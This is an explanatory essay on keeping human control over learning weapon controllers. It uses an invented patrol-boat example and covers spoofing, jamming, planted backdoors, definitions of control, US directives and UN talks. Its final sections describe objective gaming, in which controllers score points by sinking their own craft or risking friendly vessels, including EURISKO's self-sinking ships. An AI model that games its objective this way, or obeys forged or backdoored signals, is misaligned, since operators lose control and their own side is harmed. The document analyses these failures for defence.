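# Keeping human control over learning military systems: forged signals, disobedience and damage to one's own side

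## Learning weapon controllers and the three ways control can fail

A learned controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings and orders into actions. It learns its behaviour from recorded data or simulated practice, whereas an ordinary control program follows rules that a person wrote. Armed forces and their suppliers now put such networks into drones, missiles and aircraft, usually for part of the weapon's work and occasionally for nearly all of it. The operator is the person with authority to direct, restrict or stop the system during a mission.

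Weapons that select and attack targets without a human pulling the trigger, such as anti-radar missiles, have existed for decades, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military uses of the technology. Learning makes such weapons harder to predict, because the engineers who build a learned controller cannot list beforehand everything it will do. Its operator therefore needs other grounds for judging whether the system is under control, whether its protection against forged signals also makes it harder to command, and whether the goal set in training could turn it against friendly forces.

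### From readings to actions

In an invented example, six armed uncrewed boats guard a harbour mouth at speeds of up to 15 metres a second, about 29 knots. One operator ashore commands all six, and each boat carries a copy of the same learned controller. Friendly vessels (a pilot launch, a patrol boat, ferries) pass close by all day.

The controller might run ten times a second. Each time, it takes in a list of numbers representing the boat's position and speed, the radar contacts, the camera software's labels for them, the positions of the other five boats and the operator's latest order. It multiplies these by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, and repeats this through several layers. The last layer gives the action, which consists of the throttle, the rudder angle, where to point the gun and, if the designers allow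 it, whether to fire. This can be written as a = f_w(s), where s stands for the readings and orders, w for the weights and a for the action. A boat at full speed travels a metre and a half between one action and the next, and sixty metres in the four seconds an operator might need to notice something and press a button.

Training sets the weights, and engineers do it in two main ways. In imitation learning, they record skilled people steering, then adjust w until f_w(s) matches what the person did with the same readings as closely as possible. Nobody has to write the goal down, because the examples show what it is. In reinforcement learning, the network steers a simulated boat through thousands of practice runs, and a numerical score, the objective, rates each run by adding points for an intruder turned back and subtracting points for a collision. After each batch of runs, an algorithm shifts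 the weights to make the actions that led to high scores more likely. Formally, it looks for the w that maximizes the expected total r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r_t is the score at step t and T is the length of the run.

The training method affects human control of the weapon. A network trained by imitation copies its teachers' habits, including bad ones, and has little to guide it in situations they never demonstrated. Trial and error can find manoeuvres that no person would have tried, but it reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. Engineers call an objective misspecified when it gives a high score to behaviour they did not want.

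Software trained by reinforcement learning has already flown a real fighter. Wood and colleagues describe a test in which the German firm Helsing gave its Centaur software full control of a Saab Gripen-E in air combat against a piloted Gripen, with a human on board to supervise. Helsing claims that the software can acquire decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours. The claim covers only the amount of experience, not how closely the virtual combat resembles real combat.

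### Why nobody can read the rules off the weights

Suppose the harbour controller has 60 inputs, two layers of 256 units each and four outputs, which is small by present standards. It would contain 82,436 stored numbers. An engineer could print all of them but wouldn't find a separate rule for when to give way to a ferry, because that behaviour is spread across thousands of numbers that also affect everything else the boat does.

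Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two kinds of opacity that people often confuse. A system is opaque in practice when a competent person could follow its workings but there are too many connections to get through. It is opaque in principle when no user or developer can understand it at all. They hold that virtually every system trained on large datasets is opaque in both senses. Whether such systems are opaque in principle is debatable, since anyone can inspect the weights and the arithmetic, but that doesn't help an operator who has only a few seconds to act. They also observe that developers may retrain a system within months or weeks, so that a new version replaces the old one before anybody has finished reviewing it.

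It therefore matters when the learning stops. A frozen network keeps the weights it had when engineers released it. Given the same readings, it produces the same action unless the designers have added deliberate randomness or a memory of earlier readings, so earlier test results still apply to the boat in service. A network that goes on learning changes its weights in service, so the boat no longer runs the version that passed the test, and six boats with different experiences may end up with six different controllers. An enemy can also exploit this learning. A month of harmless feints along one approach, for example, could train the boats to ignore it. Wood and Rebera note that if a system may rewrite its own program during operation, nobody can establish afterwards with certainty what code was running. Saving a copy of the weights after every change would partly meet that objection, though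 investigators would have a very large number of versions to examine. Many developers compromise by retraining the network ashore and keeping it frozen between updates.

Freezing the network also has a drawback, because the harbour keeps changing after training ends. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. The simulator may have included only summer traffic and clean radar, and the boats then meet winter fog, a dredger at anchor and a ferry with a new outline. An ordinary network returns an action for any input, and it gives no sign that the input is strange unless its designers build in a warning. If the network learned by imitation, its errors can compound. A small steering error takes the boat to a spot where no human teacher ever was, the next action is a little worse, and the boat moves further from anything in the recordings.

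The size of a training set is a poor guide to this risk. The maker of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that the frames, played as film, would last between about four and nine hours, and they doubt that this is enough for a weapon likely to kill people. Running time is a rough measure, because an algorithm would learn far more from carefully chosen stills of many vehicles in many kinds of weather than from nine hours of one road. But a frame count doesn't measure that variety either, and a buyer would need to know about it.

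### Which parts are learned, and where the human stands

Designers seldom use machine learning for every function of a weapon. Navigation, target recognition, the choice of tactic and the decision to fire are separate functions, and designers can train a network for one while they write ordinary code, or keep a person, for the rest. They often train one for recognition, because nobody can write down rules for what a truck looks like from every angle. Using learning for tactics is newer. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a night mission in which three Ukrainian drones flew towards a Russian position and decided among themselves when to strike.

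The consequences of an error depend on what happens next. Wood and Rebera imagine a recognition network that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard who checks the video and sees no weapon can stop the mistake there, but if the network's output directly controls a gun, the person could be shot.

Three common phrases describe this distinction. With a human in the loop, the system cannot complete a step until a person approves it, so each harbour boat needs approval before it fires. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves the step or can halt it. The phrases fit individual functions better than whole weapons. At ten actions a second, no operator can approve each turn of the rudder, so a boat may well steer with the human on the loop and fire only with the human in it. A place in the loop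 also doesn't guarantee real power to intervene. Wood and Rebera list the usual obstacles: the person may not understand the system, may be unable to watch every step, may be too slow, or may trust the machine too readily. US directives and targeting doctrine call for more than a place in the loop.

### Learned control at the end of 2026

Most of the public evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, and most of that concerns AI used for single functions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), CSIS found AI in use for reconnaissance, target recognition and navigation, including guiding drones over the last stretch to a target, but found no system that covered the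 whole chain from finding a target to striking it. Automatic recognition, once limited to 300 metres, now reaches about a kilometre on average in combat. Ukraine bought only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which about two million drones were produced.

Two accounts go further than CSIS did. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that in 2024 ten quadcopters had searched a stretch of front near Bakhmut and attacked whatever their software recognised, with no video feed and no way for operators to intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) treats the killings as established. The details in Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* are less conclusive, because no recording of the attack exists and the makers inferred the deaths of several soldiers from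 what piloted drones showed afterwards. Kokhanovskyy said that a defence ministry ban on full autonomy in the final phase had prevented wider use. His claim, made by a supplier at an embassy press event, remains unproven.

The evidence for a Russian strike on 6 July 2026 is better. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for the New York Times that a small drone flew to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia chosen by its human programmers, where its software selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall and killed three civilians. Kramer's sources were Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage. The drones had no antennas, and investigators said their unencrypted memory held terrain images for navigation and code showing which objects the drone had been trained to attack. These look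 like stronger evidence of autonomy than the onboard Nvidia minicomputer, a module found in several types of Russian weapon, although one analyst told Kramer it was the best proof of autonomous AI. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, repeats the Times's finding without independently confirming it.

The largest plans in the United States have mostly not been carried out yet. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the forces. An interim effort, Project Agincourt, is to prepare the way. According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), he promised that the project would have rapid development cycles that join soldiers, engineers and companies, with trials in realistic exercises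 and, when possible, in combat. There are no results yet. These plans also matter for the problem of review, since each quick cycle may put a new set of weights into the field.

Vincent (2026) obtained a Pentagon memo of 30 November on the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, which she describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operational capability. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorization by statute. The National Law Review argues, citing an existing statute, that the president can create the command without new legislation, as Donald Trump did with Space Command in 2019, but that its special budget and buying powers may need legislation. For now, the Pentagon's office for unmanned systems coordinates investment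 and can enforce joint technical standards under the Pentagon's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*. U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) announced a separate regional body with the same name in April.

None of this is a count of learned controllers. "Unmanned" includes machines that a soldier drives by remote control, such as the ground robots Ukrainian troops used in an assault near Lyptsi in December 2024. "Autonomous" also includes missiles that run on hand-written rules.

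### Three failures

Control over the harbour boats can fail because an enemy steers them. The enemy may send forged orders over the command link, or feed the sensors false readings so that the controller produces the manoeuvre the enemy wants. Someone with access to the controller's training could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present.

Control can fail because nobody is steering the weapon. The operator's orders may not arrive, or a security check may reject them as forgeries. Or they may get through to a network that no longer responds to them as it did in training, because distribution shift has changed its state. The Zaporizhzhia drone was designed without a way to steer it remotely. It had no antenna, so there was no command link for an enemy to jam or forge, and its own side could not call it back.

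The boats may also harm their own side by following their objective. The sensors are accurate, the link works and no enemy has interfered, but the score rewards stopping intruders and subtracts too little for harming the pilot launch in the way. A boat can do the same damage by mistaking the launch for an intruder. Soldiers call such a mistaken attack on their own or allied forces fratricide. The cause is faulty recognition, which a better objective would not fix.

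Enemies can jam or spoof signals, and the two call for different defences. Jamming drowns out a signal so that nothing usable arrives, while spoofing supplies a false signal that the system accepts as true. If an enemy jams the satellite signals a boat uses to find its position, the receiver loses its fix, and the boat's software can detect and report the loss. If the enemy instead spoofs the signals and shifts the apparent position by half a metre a second, after five minutes the boat is 150 metres from where its instruments place it, and every reading looks normal. Jamming usually leaves nobody steering the system, whereas spoofing usually lets the enemy steer it. An attacker can also combine the two by jamming the true signal first and then sending a false one in its place.

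An operator on shore can find it hard to tell the failures apart. Suppose one boat leaves the line and heads at full speed for the pilot launch, 300 metres away, giving the operator twenty seconds to act. The operator sees the same track whether the boat is obeying a forged order, has lost its link and is acting on old instructions, or is chasing an intruder on the far side of the launch because its objective rewards the chase. If the order was forged, the boat should check incoming signals more strictly. If the objective is at fault, the operator's order to stop has to get through, and a boat set to reject sudden orders may reject it.

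## Stating what it takes for operators to be in control

When a navy says its harbour boats are "under human control", the builder may think this means the boats have a stop button, while a critic may think it means a person chooses every target. An inspector can't check the claim until someone restates it as statements that a test could prove false. Engineers, philosophers, the US Department of Defense and diplomats at the United Nations (UN) have each tried to define control, but each definition handles some cases badly.

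### Steering and seeing in control engineering

Control engineering, the field behind autopilots and thermostats, has the most exact definitions of control. A system's state is the list of numbers that, together with its future inputs, determines what it does next. The system is controllable if inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. It is observable if someone can work out its state from its inputs and outputs over a finite time.

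Suppose a boat runs along a straight channel with position p and speed v, and once a second the throttle changes its speed by u. The next position is p + v and the next speed is v + u. In matrix form, the state is x = (p, v) and its next value is Ax + Bu, where A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and B = (0, 1). Engineers test controllability by comparing B with AB, which is (1, 1). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the boat is controllable, and two throttle changes can bring it to any position and speed if the engine is strong enough. The boat is also observable from position reports alone, because a shore station can subtract each position from the next to get the speed, but it is not observable from speed reports alone, because they don't reveal its position.

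A learned controller complicates this because the network now sets u, and the operator's order is only one of its inputs. If training has left the network insensitive to that input, it returns the same u whatever the operator sends. The boat still passes the textbook test for its throttle, even though nobody can steer it from the shore. For an operator, controllability is therefore better treated as a matter of degree, measured by how reliably and promptly orders produce the intended behaviour.

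The engineering definitions don't account for a captured command link. They test whether suitable inputs exist, not who sends them, so the result is the same even if an enemy can forge orders and send the boat anywhere. They also require only that the inputs work in "a finite time", which may be longer than the twenty seconds an operator has.

### Reasons and responsibility

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven focused on whose purposes a machine serves and set two conditions for control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for its effects.

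Testers can check tracking by staging the same fast approach twice, once with an intruder and once with a ferry that has lost its steering, and seeing whether the boat treats the two differently, as the harbour commander would want. Nobody has to touch the controls during the test, so on this account a boat can be under control while it acts alone. A person who approves every request without understanding any of them has no control, even though they are in the loop.

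A boat that obeys orders but whose workings are opaque is a harder case. If Wood and Rebera are right that no user or developer can understand a network trained on large datasets, a strict reading of the tracing condition puts every boat run by such a network outside human control, even one that has promptly obeyed ten thousand stop orders. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require an understanding of the system's capabilities and effects, which is less demanding than understanding its weights, but someone then has to decide how much understanding is enough. The tracking condition also requires a decision about whose reasons count, since the navy wants intruders stopped and the port wants its ferries safe, and these aims can conflict if a ferry drifts into the line of fire.

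### Judgment, meaningful control and certification

US policy uses the term "human judgment" instead of "control". The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A US government paper of August 2018 explained that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning because the right level of judgment varies between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of one weapon. A commander who decides when, where and why to launch a homing missile exercises judgment, even though nobody steers the missile afterwards.

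This works less well for a long patrol. Suppose a commander studies the harbour traffic carefully and sends the boats out for six hours. After three hours a ceasefire begins, but the command link is dead. The commander's judgment was sound at launch and has since changed, but the boats cannot receive new orders. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether such a patrol allows an appropriate level of judgment, and no measurement would settle the disagreement.

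Supporters of a treaty prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the UN debate in 2013. M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, objects in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that people interpret it in very different ways. It could mean that a person starts the launch, perhaps from thousands of miles away, or that a person watches the weapon until impact and can abort. People often can't react in time to incoming rockets, so armed forces let systems such as Patriot and Iron Dome authorise launches themselves. A strict reading of the phrase would forbid such systems even when they protect a town, while a loose one would allow almost any weapon that a person launches.

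Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification" instead, and supports it with two accidents in which people had full control of the weapons. In May 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the planners used faulty maps and their review missed the error. In 1994 American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One investigation counted 130 human errors in the incident. A controller on a US radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but a colleague talking to the F-15s did not know.

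She concludes from these cases that control in the last seconds before an attack is worth little, because people make mistakes under stress and time pressure. In her view, the control that matters comes earlier, when senior people certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions, and when engineers certify that the weapon identifies such targets better than a person would in similar circumstances. In 2019 she judged that Tomahawk missiles met this standard against fixed, well-mapped targets, but that no machine-learning vision system met it against moving ones. She would also end US manufacturers' legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents.

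The embassy bombing also counts against Cummings's proposal, because the error arose during advance approval, the step she relies on most. Once planners have made such a mistake, only a late abort can correct it. A certificate also covers only one version of the software under a certain range of conditions, and an enemy will look for conditions outside that range. Cummings grants that engineers do not know how to predict when a vision network will misidentify something. Her argument is strongest as a demand for proof, and engineers can be required to prove that a boat halts when told to as well as that it recognises a ferry.

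### Five requirements for the harbour boats

Each case that the definitions handled badly shows something an operator needs. Observability requires the operator to see the boat's state, which includes more than position and speed. The track of the boat heading for the pilot launch did not reveal why it was going there, so the display must also show which order a boat is acting on and what it is pursuing. Controllability requires a way to send orders, and the case with twenty seconds before a collision shows that they must take effect in time. Because a link can be captured, the operator also needs assurance that no outsider can do what the operator can. The six-hour patrol shows that a boat needs limits on place, time and target, so that the commander's decisions still apply while nobody can reach it.

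The figures below are invented, and a real navy would derive its own from the harbour and the boats.

| Requirement | Measurable line for the harbour boats | What happens if only this one fails |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can see the system's state | For 99.9% of the patrol, the shore display shows each boat's position to within 10 metres, its current order, the object it is pursuing and the state of its gun, all at most one second old | The stop button works, but the operator has no reason to press it |
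| The operator can send an order | From anywhere in the patrol area, and under jamming of a stated strength, each boat acknowledges at least 999 of 1,000 genuine orders within half a second | The operator sees the boat heading for the launch and can do nothing |
| The order takes effect in time | A boat at full speed halts within 60 metres of where it was when the operator pressed "stop", and its gun does not fire later than half a second after a "hold fire" order | The boat acknowledges the order and hits the launch while slowing down |
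| No outsider can do the same | None of 10,000 forged, altered or replayed orders changes a boat's behaviour, and a boat raises an alarm before false satellite signals have shifted its apparent position by 25 metres | The enemy has controls that work as well as the operator's |
| The system stays within set limits of place, time and target | No boat goes more than 20 metres outside the charted area, fires after the patrol's end time or fires at anything the operator has not approved | The boat obeys every order, and between orders it shoots at a target nobody chose |

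The 60 metres come from a calculation of stopping distance. A boat at speed v covers v × t metres during a delay of t seconds and then needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, where a is its braking rate. With half a second of delay and braking of 2.5 metres per second squared, a boat at 15 metres a second needs 7.5 + 45 = 52.5 metres. If the operator also takes four seconds to notice the problem and press the button, the total rises to 112.5 metres. With both delays, a boat 50 metres from a stationary launch would have to keep below about 8 metres a second for a stop order to arrive in time. Designers can therefore meet part of the timing requirement by limiting speed near friendly vessels, without making the link or the operator faster.

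Testers have to measure some of the lines together. A boat that rejects every order will never obey a forged one, but its operators can't command it either. Trials with genuine and forged orders must therefore use the same boat, with the same security settings and under the same jamming. Otherwise a supplier could pass each trial with a different configuration. Requirements worded as "none" or "no boat" also need a stated number of trials.

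The percentages have to be high because an operator needs all five requirements to be met at once. If each were met 99% of the time, independently of the others, a single boat would meet all five about 95% of the time, and all six boats would do so together only about 74% of the time. These figures are only rough estimates, since real failures are not independent. One jammer, for example, can cut off the whole group.

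Tracing also requires the navy to name, for each row, a person with the training to understand the requirement and the authority to take the boats out of service if they don't meet it. Even then, an operator can meet all five requirements and approve the wrong target. The F-15 pilots misidentified the helicopters they shot down, although their missiles worked as intended.

### What Directive 3000.09 demands

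The US Department of Defense directive sets many of the same requirements, but without numbers. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If the weapon can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Read strictly, this covers a boat chasing an intruder out of the harbour. It would not by itself stop the six-hour patrol after the ceasefire, because the boats would still be inside the time and area set at launch.

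An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, and it includes unacceptable collateral damage. The cause does not matter, so a shot at the pilot launch counts whether it came from faulty recognition, a misspecified objective or a forged order. The definition of "failure" is just as broad and covers jamming, spoofing and decoys as well as coding errors and human error. Designers must minimise failures, but the Department of Defense explains that this means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's aims, and it does not specify what rate is acceptable.

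The 2012 version of the directive dealt with loss of control to unauthorised parties. The 2023 version deals with unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system", which also covers an enemy who deceives the satellite receiver without touching the command link. Designers must provide cybersecurity and protection against tampering in proportion to the harm that interference could do. The operator's display must give clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, notes that the 2023 version also requires technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain, and he connects this new requirement with the rise of deep learning. It is unclear what would satisfy it for a network with 82,436 weights.

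Many autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. The harbour boats might not need this review. As long as they fire only at individual targets that the operator has selected, they count as semi-autonomous and are exempt. If the navy let them fire under supervision without approval for each shot, they could still be exempt, provided they were defending an installation with people in it against an urgent or massed attack. They would also have to engage only equipment, so boats that fired at swimmers would not qualify for this exemption. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's design and testing rules, but the three senior officials do not check that they do. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, and Congress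 must then be notified.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for identifying targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials told the GAO that their project's requirements did not align with the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten is a small sample, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines, which come from a 2021 memo, are not binding. Still, without monitoring, nobody would know whether a fielded boat still met its five lines.

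### The overdue update, the targeting doctrine and Congress

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a new version of the directive. Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a memo ordering the military to adopt AI faster and to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV, reported a 90-day deadline, which ran out on 3 September. As of late November, the Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

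Bloomberg's story also disclosed that the US military had changed its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures by which its forces decide what to attack. The Joint Staff approved the new version in April 2026 without announcing it. A chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and leaves commanders responsible for complying with the law of war. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

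The reply describes present practice and the chapter describes a possible future, so both can be accurate. If the change came, operators would move from in the loop, where they approve each shot, to on the loop, where the boat fires unless they stop it. A boat that waits for approval does nothing irreversible if the display freezes or the link drops. Operators can stop a boat that fires by default only if the display and link are working and they have enough time to act.

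Congress may write some of this into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the main duties: systems must allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate and a fail-safe for manual control, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. The bill would also turn the directive's review process into law and create a register of failures and near misses. These duties resemble the requirements that operators can see the system's state and send it an order. The list sets no time limit for an intervention to work, so a stop command that takes a minute would arguably comply. The bill would leave testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget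 the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

None of these provisions is law yet. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its own bill on 22 July, with a programme for reporting AI incidents. On 14 July, a Senate vote to open debate failed, 50 to 46, after Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to military action against Iran. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators are still working on a joint text. Democrats will take over both chambers in the next Congress, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain.

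### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In 2023 a group of government experts began drawing up elements of a possible instrument. Its drafts of 2024 and 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". The group adopted its report in September 2026.

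The treaty's review conference in Geneva then decided what to do with that work. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the September report heavily watered down and describes how the wording changed during the conference's last night. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At around two in the morning on 21 November, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three both had been removed. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to A News, the expert group has two years to do this and will also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol.

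The United States and Russia both maintain that the existing law of war applies to these weapons. The United States adds that the right degree of human involvement depends on the weapon and the situation, so no single rule could specify it. The Associated Press reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, expressed a similar view in Florida. He can imagine AI choosing targets, but people would first need to be confident that it would deliver violence only where they intend. Russia has argued that each state should choose its own forms of human control, and its delegation in Geneva reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing it to agree to any negotiations.

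The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a binding instrument that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. A News quotes the ICRC as regretting the missed opportunity and urging states to act on the call for negotiations that 163 states made in a UN General Assembly committee in October. A ban on unpredictable weapons would matter a great deal for learned controllers, and its drafters would have to say how much unpredictability is too much. They could do so with measured lines like those for the harbour boats.

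Treaty supporters also consider national policy too weak a safeguard. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the 2023 directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Løvold, who supports a treaty, concludes that states will have to seek binding rules outside the CCW, where Russia and the United States can veto them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the same decision a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument is still possible.

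## Setting an objective that does not reward harm to one's own side

A boat that obeys every order can still do harm between orders, when its behavior depends on the objective its designers chose for training. A badly chosen objective can make a system damage its own side's units. Simple arithmetic shows how, and learned controllers in simulators have wrecked their own craft to earn points. However, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a fielded weapon attacking its own side because of its score.

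### Three causes of the same loss

Suppose one of the six harbour boats sinks during the night, and no enemy fired on it or interfered with its signals.

The designers gave points for stopping intruders and subtracted points for a lost boat, but they may have subtracted too few. If so, the boat rammed an intruder because ramming scored best, and anyone could have predicted this by adding up the points beforehand.

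Or the controller may have exploited a gap between the score and what the designers meant it to measure. Suppose the score includes the average condition of the boats in service, on a scale from 0 to 100. Five boats at 100 and one damaged boat at 40 average 90. If the damaged boat scuttles itself, the remaining five average 100, so the score rises although the navy has lost a boat. Counting a sunken boat as zero would close this gap, because the average would then fall to about 83.

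The third possibility is that another boat mistook this one for an intruder and sank it. Patriot missile batteries made this kind of error when they shot down allied aircraft in 2003. The fault would then lie in recognition rather than in the objective, because a penalty for hitting friendly vessels doesn't deter a boat whose software has labelled the friend an enemy. Better scoring helps only if the software outputs how uncertain it is. If hitting an intruder adds 10 points and hitting a friend subtracts 1,000, firing raises the expected score only when the chance that the contact is friendly is below about 1%. The boat will still fire on a real friend if its recognition network puts that chance at 0.1%.

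Engineers can separate these causes by replaying the incident in a simulator that gives the controller the true identity of every vessel. If the boat then behaves well, recognition was at fault. If it repeats the harm, engineers can compare the score of that run with the score for the behaviour they wanted. If the harmful run scores higher, the objective is the likely cause. If it scores lower, training did not teach the network to maximise the score in that situation, and rewriting the score would not help.

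### The price of a boat

In the harbour, stopping an intruder scores 10 points and losing a boat costs c points. A boat can ram the intruder, which succeeds 90% of the time and always destroys the boat. It can shadow the intruder, staying close and blocking its path, which succeeds 60% of the time and loses the boat 5% of the time. Or it can stay in port and score nothing. The expected scores are:

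- ramming: 0.9 × 10 − c = 9 − c
- shadowing: 0.6 × 10 − 0.05c = 6 − 0.05c
- staying in port: 0

Ramming beats shadowing when 9 − c is greater than 6 − 0.05c, or when c is below 3/0.95 (about 3.2). Staying in port beats shadowing when 0.05c is greater than 6, or when c is above 120.

| Cost of a lost boat (c) | Ramming | Shadowing | Port | Behaviour that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 | 0 | Ramming |
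| 2 | 7 | 5.9 | 0 | Ramming |
| 10 | −1 | 5.5 | 0 | Shadowing |
| 100 | −91 | 1 | 0 | Shadowing |
| 150 | −141 | −1.5 | 0 | Staying in port |

The range from 3.2 to 120 is wide, but it depends on the simulator's figures. If winter fog raises the real chance of losing a shadowing boat from 5% to 15%, staying in port becomes the better choice once c is above 40. If a navy had set c at 100, its boats would keep shadowing because their weights come from the summer figures, and they would lose an average of 9 points per intruder.

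The length of the practice runs also matters. Suppose c is zero and each run contains a single intruder. Ramming earns 9 points and shadowing earns 6, so ramming scores higher, because the boat has nothing left to do after the encounter. If a second intruder follows and the boat is alone, ramming the first still earns 9 points but ends the boat's run. Shadowing the first and ramming the second earns 6 + 0.95 × 9, or about 14.6. Under the same scoring rule, the boat now earns more by surviving its first encounter, though it still gains nothing by surviving the last. Short runs take less computing to simulate, but they can train a controller to treat a boat as worthless after a few minutes.

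Rare harm to friendly vessels needs a much larger penalty than one might expect. Suppose stopping an intruder earns 10 points, and a short cut past the pilot launch raises the chance of doing so from 60% to 80%. The short cut doesn't change the risk to the boat itself, but the boat hits the launch once in every 500 encounters. The short cut then adds 2 points on average from stopping intruders. A penalty of 500 for hitting the launch is fifty times the reward for stopping an intruder, yet it takes off only 1 point on average, so the short cut still scores higher. The penalty has to exceed 1,000 to change that. Even then, the boat may be slow to learn to avoid the short cut, because about four in five batches of 100 such encounters contain no collision, and each of those batches pushes the weights towards the short cut.

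### EURISKO's expendable fleets

The best-known example of a program sacrificing its own ships predates modern neural networks. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University, designed fleets for Traveller, a science-fiction war game. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes the 1981 national championship in San Mateo, California, where each player could spend an imaginary trillion credits on up to 100 ships. EURISKO worked with rules of thumb. It varied a fleet, simulated a battle against another fleet, and used the differences between winner and loser to form new design rules. Johnson reports about 10,000 simulated battles.

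Most players brought about twenty large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and fitted with many small weapons. Lenat's 1983 paper on the program, *EURISKO*, describes the usual course of a battle. In the first exchange of fire, EURISKO lost about 15 ships and the enemy about 5. After four exchanges, EURISKO had lost 50 ships and the enemy 19 of its 20, and a fifth exchange finished the battle. The tournament rules restored the winner's whole fleet before the next round, so losing ships carried no penalty as long as the side won, which is equivalent to setting c to zero in the harbour example.

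The story of ships sinking themselves comes from the rule changes the organisers made for 1982. In a companion paper, also from 1983, Lenat writes that these changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so as not to reduce the agility of the whole fleet. If a fleet is only as agile as its slowest ship, sinking a crippled one raises the fleet's measured agility.

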